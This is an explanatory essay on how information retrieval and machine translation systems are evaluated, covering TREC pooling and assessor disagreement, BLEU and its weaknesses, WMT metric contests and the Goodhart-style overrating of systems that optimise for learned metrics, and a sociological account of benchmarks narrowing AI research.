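Cranfield 2 worked because people could check 1,400 documents against every question. By the 1970s commercial systems were searching hundreds of thousands of documents. NIST's TREC conferences, which began in 1992, made tests of that size possible. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes how TREC's main task worked in the first eight years.

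Each year, NIST staff first wrote roughly 50 topics. Each topic had a short title, a one-sentence description and a longer narrative defining what counted as relevant. One title was "Impact of foreign textile imports on U.S. textile industry". Under its narrative, the impact could be positive or negative, and the industry included dyeing and spinning. For each topic, participants returned a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents. One system's set of lists is called a run.

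NIST then decided which documents to judge. TREC-8, the 1999 TREC collection, had about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, or some 26 million pairs. An assessor who judged two documents a minute for eight hours a day would need over a century of working days to finish. NIST instead used pooling, which Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in the 1970s. It took the top 100 documents from many of the runs, merged them, and had people judge only those. Everything outside the pool counted as irrelevant. Pooling reduced the work to about 75 person-days a year.

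The assessor, usually the person who had written the topic, saw the documents in an order that did not reveal which system had ranked them highly. The assessor judged a document relevant if any part of it was relevant, however small.

The main score was average precision. Go down a system's list, and at each relevant document work out what share of the documents so far are relevant. Add up these shares and divide by R, the number of known relevant documents for the topic:

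AP = (1/R) × Σ P(k) × rel(k).

Here P(k) is the share of the top k documents that are relevant, and rel(k) is 1 if the document at rank k is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Relevant documents that the system never returns add nothing to the sum but still count in R. The mean over all topics is called mean average precision, or MAP.

### A document nobody judged

Suppose the topic is crashes caused by driver fatigue. Two older systems, A and B, look for the words "driver" and "fatigue", and the organiser pools the top three documents from each. The pool contains D1, D2, D3 and D4. The assessor finds all but D3 relevant, so R is 3.

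A year later someone builds a system that looks for similar meanings. It ranks D6 and D7 first and second. Both are reports of lorry crews falling asleep at the wheel, which is what the searcher wanted, but neither contains the word "fatigue" and no assessor has seen them, so they count as irrelevant. The documents judged relevant are at ranks 3, 4 and 5, so the new system's average precision is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 3, or 0.48.

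| System | Ranking | AP from the old pool | AP once someone judges D6 and D7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D1, D2, D3, D4, D5 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| B | D2, D1, D4, D3, D5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| New | D6, D7, D1, D2, D4 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The best system ranks last because it found relevant documents that earlier systems had missed. If this happened often, TREC would have favored old methods over better new ones.

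### Swapping the assessors

More basically, critics worried that a different assessor would have produced a different winner. Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested this in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. For each topic in the fourth TREC, two additional assessors re-judged a sample of up to 200 documents that the original assessor had called relevant and 200 that the original assessor had rejected. Agreement was poor, with an overlap of around 0.4 between two assessors' judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

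Each of about 50 topics had three assessors, so Voorhees could make more than 10²² different answer keys by choosing one assessor per topic. She took a sample of these keys, ranked all the competing systems by each one, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

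NIST puts the average tau at 0.938, meaning about 3% of pairs changed places. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.890 for Voorhees's study, or between 5% and 6% of pairs. Both tau values are surprisingly high given how little the judges agreed.

The scores themselves did change with the assessor, but the order of the systems can survive because they are all scored against the same assessor's judgments. Averaging over topics also helps. Suppose a change of assessor moves the gap between two systems by about 0.10 on a typical topic, in a random direction. Over 50 topics, the average gap moves by only about 0.10/√50, or 0.014, so a lead of 0.05 is fairly safe. In an earlier experiment with 48 queries, Salton and his colleague Michael Lesk found a further reason. Assessors disagreed mostly about documents low in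 the rankings, which have little effect on the scores.

All this depends on the assessors' quirks being unrelated to which system found the document, and on the assessors being competent. In a later study that Sanderson describes, people who knew the subject produced similar rankings of the systems, but motivated people who didn't know it produced a different ranking.

### What pooling misses

The pools did miss relevant documents. Donna Harman, who headed TREC, had assessors look at the documents ranked 101 to 200, just below the pool. They found 11% more relevant documents for a sample of topics at the second TREC, and 21% more at the third.

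Justin Zobel fitted a curve to the number of relevant documents found at each pool depth and estimated that judging to depth 500 would find roughly twice as many as judging to depth 100. He then tested whether the missing documents put particular systems at a disadvantage. For each run in turn, he deleted the relevant documents that only that run had contributed, as though it had never been in the pool, and scored it again. The score changed by an average of 0.5% on one year's collection and 2.2% on another. The pools missed many relevant documents, but this affected all systems about equally, so Zobel thought that researchers who had not contributed runs could safely use the collections.

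However, his experiment could not show what would happen to a system unlike any of those in the pool. Every run he removed had been built in the same few years as the rest, often by a group with other runs still in the pool.

In 2005, Chris Buckley, who ran a small company called Sabir Research, entered such a system in a TREC test that used about a million news articles and the same 50 topics as an earlier collection. Other systems mostly started from the words in the topic, but Buckley's used 250 words per topic that were common in documents assessors had judged relevant in the earlier collection. His run contributed 2,750 documents to the pool, including 405 relevant ones that none of the 49 other runs had contributed. It scored 0.266, but would have scored 0.202 without its own contributions to the pool.

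Buckley and three NIST researchers, Voorhees among them, worked out why. Most systems sensibly rank documents containing the title words first. A small collection has few enough of these that a pool 100 deep also includes other kinds of document, but a larger collection has enough of them to fill the pool. On average, a title word appeared in 59% of the relevant documents in the older collection and 72% in the new one, where the pool was only 55 deep. The researchers suspected that two collections of 25 million web pages had the same problem, because a title word appeared in almost nine out of ten of the relevant documents there. Zobel's test had given little sign of a problem in the second of these, because nearly all the runs ranked documents with title words first, so removing one run changed little.

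In 2010, Sanderson knew of no other run that would have suffered in this way, but noted that few researchers had looked. The pool still allowed a fair comparison among the systems that contributed to it, but it might not be fair to later systems of a new kind.

### Improvements over weak baselines

TREC listed every group's scores together, so weak systems were easy to spot. After the evaluation, anyone could run their own tests on the collection and choose which system to compare theirs with.

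Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, examined how researchers had used that freedom. Their workshop paper from the same year, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, gives the numbers. They recorded the scores before and after the proposed improvement in each of 108 papers from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Many of the papers reported significant gains, but scores on the collection from the seventh TREC showed no upward trend over the years. Across the main task's collections, they found only three papers that beat the best automatic run from the original TREC conference. A free search program called Terrier, released in 2005, scored higher on the seventh TREC's collection than all but four of the results published since.

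This can happen without anyone reporting a false number. If the best known system scores 0.30, a researcher can start from one that scores 0.20, raise it to 0.22, and truthfully report a 10% improvement. If others do the same for ten years, the field will have dozens of reported improvements and no system better than 0.30. The 108 papers also shared less data than they appeared to, because they had combined and trimmed 11 basic collections into 83 different ones. This made it hard to notice that the scores weren't rising.

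One objection is that the best of many TREC entries is a harsh standard, because it will have been partly lucky. Armstrong and colleagues accepted this but replied that later researchers had years of hindsight that the original entrants lacked. Methods of that period may also have nearly reached their limit on news articles, whereas scores on a web search task from 2003 kept rising. But a plateau would not explain why so many papers started from scores below it. Armstrong and colleagues proposed stricter reporting and a public database of past results. They admitted that reviewers who used the database might reject most new methods.

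Lin (2018) made the same complaint about papers on neural networks for search, and pointed to two whose results were no better than those of a well-tuned older method.

### What searchers do with the results

Some critics doubted that a better score meant a better search engine, and Cleverdon himself had reservations. He could remember only four occasions in forty years as a librarian when someone wanted every relevant paper, although early tests put great weight on finding them all. He also used figures from a 1968 evaluation of MEDLARS, an American medical literature service, to show how easily a different assumption about the user can reverse a ranking. One centre found 69% of the relevant papers, and 41% of what it returned was relevant. Another found only 43%, but 57% of what it returned was relevant. If each irrelevant paper costs the user 20 cents in wasted time, the first centre delivers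 relevant papers more cheaply, at $1.42 each against $2.13. But if the user wants just thirty papers and any more are a nuisance, the second centre is cheaper, at $4.13 against $5.30.

Experiments with real searchers gave mixed results. William Hersh and colleagues took two systems with significantly different scores on a small test collection and found no significant difference in how well people performed with them. In another study that Sanderson describes, 36 people searched either with a normal web search engine or with a version that secretly started its results at rank 300. People were about equally successful with either version, because those with the worse one typed more queries. But when Paul Thomas and David Hawking showed people Google's top ten results beside those ranked 21 to 30, the participants clearly preferred the top ten.

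These findings are compatible because people can complete a task with a worse search system and still prefer a better one. Test scores seem to be a fair guide to which system people would choose, but a poor guide to how much more they would get done with it. Voorhees (2019), in *The Evolution of Cranfield*, attributes the method's success to its limitations. In her view, ranking documents for a fixed topic is close enough to real searching to be informative, and simple enough to be inexpensive and widely useful. NIST could not have compared a hundred runs in a year if it had tried to include everything users do.

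### Neural systems and old answer keys

Like the newcomer in the example about tired drivers, neural search systems can match a question to a document that shares few words with it. Two groups of researchers tested whether pooling is unfair to these systems and reached opposite conclusions.

Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, used runs from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, which had 43 queries. They imitated an old collection by pooling the top ten documents from only about half of the traditional, non-neural runs. They ranked the neural systems with this reduced pool and compared that ranking with the full pool's. For finding short passages, tau was 0.57 on the track's main measure. It was 0.004 on a measure based only on the first relevant result, so there the reduced pool gave almost no information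 about which neural systems were better. Pools made from half of the neural runs gave 0.87 and 0.81 on the same two measures.

Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, reexamined the 1999 collection. They ran three neural systems and two traditional ones on it, pooled the results with some old runs that had never been in the pool, and had assessors judge the 3,842 unjudged documents in the new pool. Only 158 were relevant, and adding them to the answer key hardly changed the order of the 134 runs (tau above 0.99).

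The depth of the pools probably explains much of the difference. In 1999 NIST had pooled 71 runs to depth 100, including several by people who searched by hand and found documents that automatic systems missed. Yilmaz and colleagues had only 11 traditional runs to divide, and they acknowledge that a larger and more varied set might have done better. The result on the old collection may also be due to the poor performance of the neural systems tested on it. The best of them came 52nd, and the other two came below a standard word-matching method. Voorhees and colleagues had trained them on web passages and not adapted them to news, which they concede is a weakness. A stronger neural system might have found more relevant documents that the 1999 assessors had missed.

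Parry and colleagues then repeated the assessor swap for neural systems. Eight retrieval researchers re-judged documents from the 2019 track, with two researchers judging each query. That track had no narratives to explain what the searcher wanted, so for "dog day afternoon meaning", the judges could not tell whether the person was asking about the phrase or the film. Overlap with the original judgements fell to about 0.15 on the track's four-grade relevance scale, but the two sets of judgements still ranked the systems similarly, with a tau of 0.897.

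However, systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, varied most in rank under the new judgements. Tau can easily stay high despite such changes. If 40 systems compete and the winner drops to fifth while the others keep their order, only 4 of 780 pairs change order and tau is still 0.99. But someone who wanted to know whether the new kind of system was best would get a different answer.

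Parry and colleagues also scored the new human judges as if they were a search system. The judges' combined opinion scored about 0.81 against the original judgements, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best published systems score 0.78–0.80. A system that scored higher than the judges might only have learned the original assessors' tastes, so Parry and colleagues conclude that a test collection can expire.

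### Language models as judges

A new collection requires new judgements, and some researchers now use a large language model to grade each document against the query, as an assessor would.

A model can judge far more documents than TREC's assessors could in their 75 days. It could also cover many more topics, which would help because differences between topics are the largest source of variation in scores. It could remove the penalty in the example about tired drivers by judging any document outside the pool as soon as a new system returned it. Human assessors disagree with each other so much that it seems unreasonable to expect a model to agree perfectly with any one of them. Supporters can argue that if replacing one assessor with another hardly changes the ranking, replacing an assessor with a model may not change it much either.

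But swapping one human judge for another is safe only because their quirks are unrelated to the systems they judge, and many of the best search systems are now built on language models or trained on their output. Suppose two systems each return ten documents, of which six are relevant. The first system's four mistakes come from crude word matching, and a language model acting as judge catches all of them. The second system uses that same model to rank documents, so its four mistakes are documents that the model wrongly rates as relevant. The model is likely to make the same errors when it judges them. If it does, the second system scores ten out of ten and the first scores six, although they are equally good.

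Opponents can also object that the judge limits how high a system can score, because a system that understood documents better than the judge would lose marks wherever the two disagreed. Human assessors also limit scores, as the figure of 0.81 shows, but they can at least claim to know what a human searcher was looking for.

A high overall tau between a model's ranking and a human one would not answer either objection, because the systems most likely to benefit may be only a few of those ranked. It would be better to have people re-judge the documents that only systems based on language models ranked highly, and see whether those systems keep their lead.

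## Machine translation: studies that compare automatic scores with human judgement

Unlike a speech recogniser, a translation program has no single correct output to match, because two good translators will seldom write the same sentence. Researchers can ask people to rate each translation, which is slow and expensive, or have a program compare it with a human translation, which is quick but may reward the wrong things. Since the 1990s they have often done both on the same translations, so it is possible to check when the automatic score and the human judges rank the same system first.

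### The DARPA evaluations of 1992–94

American funders had largely given up on machine translation after the ALPAC report. When DARPA returned to the field in the early 1990s, it paid for three projects with very different designs. IBM's Candide was statistical, and learned to translate French into English from a large collection of Canadian parliamentary proceedings in both languages. Three universities built Pangloss, which relied on grammar and hand-built knowledge to translate Spanish, with a person helping to resolve ambiguities. Lingstat, from Dragon Systems, combined statistics with linguistics and was meant to give someone who knew no Japanese enough cues to write an English translation.

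*The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) explains how the organisers tried to compare systems that translated from different languages. In 1992 they had professionals translate English newspaper articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, and each system then translated its version back into English. Readers answered multiple-choice questions about the result. The organisers stopped using this test to compare the systems directly, because a low score might have been due to the professional translation. They also stopped using a panel of expert translators, who were hard to recruit for a week and found it hard to agree.

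Three measures remained in use. For adequacy, English speakers judged how much of the information in each short fragment of a professional translation appeared in the machine's version. For fluency, they judged whether each sentence of the machine's version was good English, without looking at the professional translation. For comprehension, they answered six questions about each passage. All scores ran from 0 to 1. In January 1994, 30 people each spent a day on these tasks and made an average of 769 judgements. They judged translations by the research systems and by 13 systems that companies and institutions already used in their daily work.

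| Measure | Candide (French) | Best French | Pangloss (Spanish) | Best Spanish | Lingstat (Japanese) | Best Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.78 | 0.85 (XLT) | 0.57 | 0.80 (Spanam) | 0.51 | 0.51 (Lingstat) |
| Fluency | 0.52 | 0.55 (XLT) | 0.18 | 0.52 (Spanam) | 0.11 | 0.21 (NEC's Pivot) |
| Adequacy | 0.64 | 0.79 (XLT) | 0.38 | 0.72 (Spanam) | 0.15 | 0.22 (Pivot, Systran) |

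Systems already in daily use scored highest on every measure except comprehension of translations from Japanese. Candide nearly matched the best French system for fluency but was well behind for adequacy, so it produced plausible English that had lost part of the French meaning. One might expect this failure from a method that relies heavily on which word sequences are probable in English. The human measures did not always rank the same system first. Among the Japanese systems, Lingstat's output was the least fluent and the least adequate, but its readers answered the most questions correctly.

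None of this settled whether it was better to write rules or to learn from data. The older systems had years of use behind them, and White and colleagues concluded only that a variety of approaches had merit, particularly once they had matured in use. The table gives results for machines working alone. In the first rounds the organisers had also tested people working with the systems, but they stopped in August 1994 because the scores reflected the person's skill and the quality of the software tools. The change made the test a better measure of the systems themselves, but it removed the human help that Pangloss's designers had been counting on. In 1991 everyone had expected that help to make Pangloss the most accurate system at the start. Working alone in January 1994, it came last in Spanish on all three measures.

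### How BLEU scores a translation

An evaluation that takes thirty readers a full day is practical once or twice a year, but not for a researcher who changes a program every day. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, which automatically scores a machine translation by comparing it with one or more human reference translations.

Suppose the reference is "the bank will close its branch in Leeds on Friday". BLEU breaks the machine's translation into overlapping sequences of one, two, three and four words, called n-grams. For each length n, it works out the share of these sequences that also occur in the reference:

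pₙ = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the machine's translation.

A repeated sequence counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in a reference. Under this rule, known as clipping, a system that wrote "bank bank bank bank" would get credit for one word out of four, rather than all four, if the reference contained "bank" once.

BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four shares, the fourth root of their product. A translation with the right words in a scrambled order has few matching sequences of three or four words, and one low share makes the product low.

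The shares depend only on what the system wrote, so a system could do well by writing just the few words it was sure of. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. If c is the length of the machine's translation and r is the length of the reference, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The full score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The table applies this to three translations of the sentence about the bank.

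| Machine's translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the bank will close its branch in Leeds on Monday | 9/10 | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 1 | 0.88 |
| on Friday the bank will shut its branch in Leeds | 9/10 | 6/9 | 3/8 | 1/7 | 1 | 0.42 |
| the bank will close | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The brevity penalty correctly lowers the score of the four-word fragment. But the translation with the wrong day scores more than twice as high as the one with the right day, because the good translator moved "on Friday" to the front and wrote "shut" instead of "close".

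BLEU's designers meant it for a whole test set, so it is unfair to judge it by one sentence. The program adds up the matches over all the sentences before it divides, so good luck with one sentence may offset bad luck with another. Using several references also helps, because one of them may contain the word the translation used, such as "shut". Papineni's team reported that BLEU ranked five Chinese-to-English systems much as people did and could tell human translations from machine ones.

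### Daily tests and tuning

BLEU, like word error rate in speech recognition, let researchers score a new version of their system whenever they liked. Once someone had paid for the reference translations, each scoring cost almost nothing.

Researchers soon used the score to tune translation systems as well as to evaluate them. A statistical translation system combines several components, such as one that estimates how likely an English phrase is to translate a French one and another that estimates how likely the whole English sentence is. Each component needs a weight. From 2003, researchers used minimum error rate training, which automatically adjusts the weights to get the best possible score, usually BLEU, on a set of practice sentences. People who wrote translation rules by hand had no comparable set of weights for a program to adjust.

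In the early 2000s, NIST ran a yearly evaluation of machine translation from Chinese and Arabic into English. It scored the output with BLEU and also paid people to rate it for adequacy and fluency. In the 2005 Arabic test, people rated six fully automatic systems, all of them statistical systems that translate phrase by phrase. All six were trained on the same collection of translated texts, and most were tuned to score well on BLEU.

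Human checks were less regular elsewhere. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) complained that conference papers routinely claimed better translation based on a higher BLEU score, without showing a single example. They also complained that workshops often ranked systems by BLEU with no human check.

### Where people and BLEU disagreed

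Callison-Burch and colleagues began by pointing out that BLEU does not restrict the order of the matching pieces. If you cut a translation wherever two neighbouring words do not occur together in the reference, you can shuffle the pieces without lowering the score. The good translation of the sentence about the bank has ten words and six matching pairs, so it falls into four pieces, which can go in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. One of these is "shut on Friday its branch in Leeds the bank will", which also scores 0.42. Some translations in the 2005 NIST test had more than 10⁷³ such orders.

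Real systems do not shuffle their output at random, so this shows only that BLEU could go wrong. It did go wrong in the NIST results for the Arabic test, where one of the seven entries came first with the human judges but sixth by BLEU. In the reference translation of one sentence, an Iranian official, Kharazi, would boycott a conference. That entry's translation was that he "will not attend", and its two judges gave it 4 and 5 out of 5 for adequacy. The entry that came second by BLEU left out the boycott and got 2 and 3, even though the two sentences had about the same number of matches with the references.

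Across all seven entries, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in human scores for adequacy and almost none of the variation in their scores for fluency. Without the entry that people preferred, these figures rose to 87% and 74%. BLEU was therefore a good guide to the order of six very similar systems, but not to how they compared with a different one.

The odd entry was not purely machine translation, since English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among the machine's alternatives and edited the result. Callison-Burch also had some interest in the entry's reputation, because he had written its description for the contest. Neither fact excuses the metric, which was meant only to measure which translations were better, regardless of who or what had produced them.

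Callison-Burch and colleagues then ran a test without the human helpers. They compared Systran, a commercial system based on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems on French sentences from the European Parliament. One statistical system had learned from the full collection of the Parliament's proceedings, about 14 to 15 million words in each language. The other had learned from only 1/64 of that text, which gave it a BLEU score slightly above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system and found Systran far better than its BLEU score implied.

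The choice of text probably contributed to this. The statistical systems were trained on the same parliamentary proceedings that the test sentences came from, so they would have picked up the Parliament's stock phrases, which were common in the references. Systran might have produced the same meaning in other words, and BLEU gives no credit for that.

### Had the metric prejudged the dispute?

Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought BLEU was useful for tracking changes to a single system, tuning, and comparing systems with similar designs. They advised against using it to compare systems with radically different strategies, which was the comparison needed to settle the dispute between rule-based and statistical translation.

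The organisers of the DARPA tests had seen this danger. White and colleagues thought that linguistic methods might do better on long stretches of text, such as whole clauses, and that statistical methods might do better on short strings that ignored grammar. They chose the fragments for the adequacy test to favour neither. BLEU counts strings of one to four words and ignores grammar, so by their reasoning it favoured statistical methods. The bias also affected research on statistical systems. Some researchers had tried adding grammar, or a component that works out which meaning of a word is intended, without raising their BLEU scores. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested re-examining this work, because the translations might have improved in ways that BLEU did not measure.

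However, BLEU was not the only evidence. NIST's human judges would have noticed a rule-based system that translated Arabic better than the statistical ones, just as they noticed the edited entry. No such system was among the 2005 entries, which suggests that nobody had a strong one. It may also mean that the builders of rule-based systems saw no point in entering a contest whose best-known score put their systems at a disadvantage.

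BLEU scores in 2005 correctly favoured learning from data over writing rules, but they were not good evidence for it. Later human ratings are better evidence. In 2025, human judges at the field's main contest put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, ahead of other systems in 14 of the language pairs they examined. Rules survive in a few places where there is little text to learn from. For example, the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a system for Northern Sámi and English built by combining dictionaries and translation rules. The phrase-by-phrase statistical systems that did so well in 2005 have also fallen out of use, because neural networks overtook them.

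### A hundred alternatives

Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, reviewed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that researchers had proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better than BLEU. Yet over the same years, a growing number of papers drew their conclusions from differences in BLEU alone, with no human evaluation and no test of whether the difference could be due to chance.

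Many papers also compared their scores with ones copied from earlier work, without checking that the data and the scoring were the same. Small differences in scoring can matter. If the sentence about the bank ends with a full stop, and the scoring program counts the full stop as a word, the translation with the wrong day scores 0.81 instead of 0.88. The effect would be smaller over a long test set, but most of the improvements that papers report are small too.

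This looks like lock-in, although each researcher had a sensible reason to stay with BLEU. Reviewers knew what a BLEU score meant, and earlier papers had reported it. A researcher who switched to one of the 108 alternatives could not have compared their results with those papers, and would have had to justify choosing that metric over the others. Somebody had to show which alternative was best before researchers could switch to it together.

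### A common task for metrics

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) began as a small workshop. *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) describes the translation contest it has run every year since 2005, with a free baseline system called Moses to make it easy for newcomers to take part. In 2006, 14 teams entered, including companies and individual graduate students. Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, scored the entries with BLEU and also had people rate them for fluency and adequacy.

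Because WMT kept collecting human ratings, it could also turn the argument about which metric to use into a common task, with those ratings as the ground truth. Competitors in this contest submit scoring programs instead of translations. Each program scores the translations from the main contest, and the organisers rank the programs by how closely their scores follow the human ratings. Under the rules that WMT (2026) published for the latest round, the organisers measure this agreement on both single segments of text and whole test sets.

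Learned metrics did best. These are neural networks trained on many human-rated translations to predict how people would rate a new one. They do not need matching words, so they can learn that "shut" and "close" mean much the same. The metrics contest's 2022 results paper was subtitled "Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust".

The case against BLEU was strong, since it rested on years of ratings and a test that any metric could enter. The case for any particular replacement was weaker. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models were good at ranking whole systems, while older metrics that use a reference were better at judging single segments. So the best metric depends on whether someone wants to choose a system or find the bad translations in a document.

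### Systems that suit the metric

A modern translation system can write a hundred versions of a sentence and keep the one that a learned metric scores highest. This often improves the translation, but it also selects for sentences that the metric overrates. If the organisers of a contest then use the same metric, or a similar one, the system's score will overstate its quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

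WMT's organisers anticipated this in 2025. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, released an automatic ranking in August so that competitors could write their papers, and warned that it might be biased towards systems that choose their output in this way. That ranking put an entry called Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every language pair but one. Human judges later rated the entry considerably lower than the best systems, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

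It was still a good system, in the top group for 10 language pairs among the smaller systems that had to publish their weights. But anyone relying on the automatic ranking would have concluded that it was the best system in the world for almost every language tested.

For the next round, WMT (2026) announced that people would judge every system except obviously broken ones, and that it would no longer use automatic scores to drop weak systems. It also stopped publishing a preliminary automatic ranking. These changes came twenty years after Callison-Burch and colleagues advised against using BLEU, an automatic score, to compare very different systems.

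### References that are no longer the best

In 2025, human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. This is a problem for every metric that uses a reference translation, because a system that translates better than the person who wrote the reference can lose marks for differing from it. TREC's answer keys have a similar problem, because a search system can surpass the people who judged the documents.

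*REBEAL* (2026) tests how mistakes in the reference translation affect automatic rankings. It ranks nine systems, which make 36 pairs, first with clean references and then with references that contain one of seven kinds of planted error. For five kinds, at most two pairs change order. When the planted error replaces one name with another, chrF and BERTScore, which compare a translation closely with the reference, reverse eight pairs, while the learned metrics xCOMET and MetricX reverse two or three. But when the reference is in the wrong language, chrF hardly changes its ranking and the learned metrics change theirs more, so neither type of metric is safer in general.

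WMT's 2026 contest had ten language pairs with no human reference, partly because good references are expensive. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make substitutes. The researchers had seven AI models translate 3,277 documents, with various instructions, and used learned metrics that need no reference to pick the best version of each. A language identification program flagged 154 of the chosen texts as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms, in which the program mistook Indonesian for Malay, and most of the rest were in Russian or Ukrainian. For 51 of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, the version chosen with these metrics was in Russian.

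The metrics had evidently rewarded fluent writing that kept the meaning, and gave little weight to whether the reader would know the language. A person who asked for Kazakh would have seen the mistake at once. Kanojia and colleagues knew what to look for, so they could easily remove all the flagged texts by subtracting points for the wrong language. This barely changed the average score on MetricX, the metric they trusted most.

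They discovered another mistake only when the human ratings arrived. MetricX had rated TranslateGemma best of the seven models, but human judges gave its chosen translations an average of 54 out of 100, compared with 81 for those from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 79 for those from GPT-5.5. Only one of the seven models did worse. Harder texts do not explain the gap, although each model's average covers different documents. Gemini had also entered the contest separately, and that entry scored about the same on the documents where the metrics had chosen one of the weaker models as it did on the others.

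Both MetricX and TranslateGemma come from Google. Kanojia and colleagues warn in general that developers may have tuned translation systems on the same families of metrics later used to evaluate them, but they do not show that anyone trained TranslateGemma to score well on MetricX. They also checked their metrics against the 2025 human ratings. When two translations of the same text differed in quality, the metrics gave the higher score to the one people rated better only 56–58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the systems were good by then, so the differences were small and hard to judge.

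The substitute references worked better than this suggests. Kanojia and colleagues used them to rank 30 systems with chrF, which counts shared sequences of letters, and compared the result with the human judges' ranking. Kendall's tau was 0.83, compared with 0.82 when they used references written by a person. The mistakes in individual documents mostly averaged out, as they had when TREC changed its assessors. The exception was GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the substitute references and ranked first by chrF but eighth with the human judges.

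The ranking of systems also depends on how the human scores are averaged. The 2026 judges marked errors and scored each segment, but a software document could have up to 37 segments, while each video transcript counted as one. When every segment counts equally, the substitute references rank 13th of 44 systems, and machine translations that people had corrected rank 8th. When the scores are first averaged within each document, the substitute references fall to 20th and the corrected translations rise to 2nd.

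## Interviews and publication data on how benchmarks narrowed AI research

Machine translation researchers kept using BLEU for years after they had better metrics. Critics of benchmarks also argue that ranking work by its scores led AI research as a whole to neglect almost every kind of method except one. The sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) make the fullest case for this in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They interviewed 45 people, including researchers, executives and some of the officials who set up the first American evaluations, and also counted papers.

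### Organic and formal evaluation

Scientists in most fields judge work by what Koch and Peterson call organic evaluation. A few reviewers accept a paper, and over the following years other scientists build on it or ignore it. Nobody is in charge, and each scientist weighs several things, such as whether the idea is new, robust, efficient or important. In formal evaluation, a central body picks one or a few measures, which give everybody a quick and clear result. A restaurant's hygiene rating, for example, is a formal evaluation. It is harder to dispute than the restaurant's reputation among its neighbours, which is organic, but it doesn't measure whether the food is good.

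According to Koch and Peterson, organic evaluation never worked well in early AI research because the founders disagreed about what intelligence was. John McCarthy thought the highest form of intelligence was reasoning by the rules of logic. Marvin Minsky thought intelligence would emerge from many limited modules working together. They began as close colleagues at MIT but drifted apart, and McCarthy later spoke of "separate empires". DARPA gave the leading groups two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched the researchers' presentations for signs of nervousness.

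According to Koch and Peterson, benchmarking ended these quarrels by judging systems only on predictive accuracy, which is how often a system gives the right answer on data it has not seen before. Researchers no longer had to agree on how the mind works, or on whether a good program should be simple, explainable or able to work with little data. The main example is the speech contest that Charles Wayne ran for DARPA in 1987, in which BBN's hidden Markov model narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon. Koch and Peterson write that DARPA invited five more teams the next year and the statistical method won decisively.

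Pallett's reports show that the first test lacked several of the usual safeguards, which makes its result look weaker. They also list only two new competitors by early 1989. People recalling the tests more than thirty years later may have merged several rounds into one.

The contests displaced the argument about how minds work because researchers no longer had to win it. Koch and Peterson describe something similar in biology. Biologists had long held a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. By 2021 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had more or less solved that task, but scientists were no closer to understanding how a protein folds into its shape.

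### The figures behind "monoculture"

Koch and Peterson argue that AI research had become a monoculture, like a farm that grows a single crop, which can be very productive but leaves little variety. To show this, they searched 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 in 14 leading venues, for keywords from five approaches to AI, and estimated how fast new papers on each approach were appearing. Until about 2012, several approaches were popular at different times. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, a year after a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet photograph-labelling contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. The number of papers on the other approaches stayed roughly level.

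Koch and Peterson treat this as a decline because the field was growing exponentially. Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers in one year are about a certain method, and a few years later 200 of 4,000 are. The method's share has fallen from 20% to 5%, though as many people may be working on it as before. The counts are therefore good evidence that deep learning (neural networks with many layers) came to dominate, but weaker evidence that it drew researchers away from other methods, since newcomers may have chosen deep learning while everyone else kept working on what they had before.

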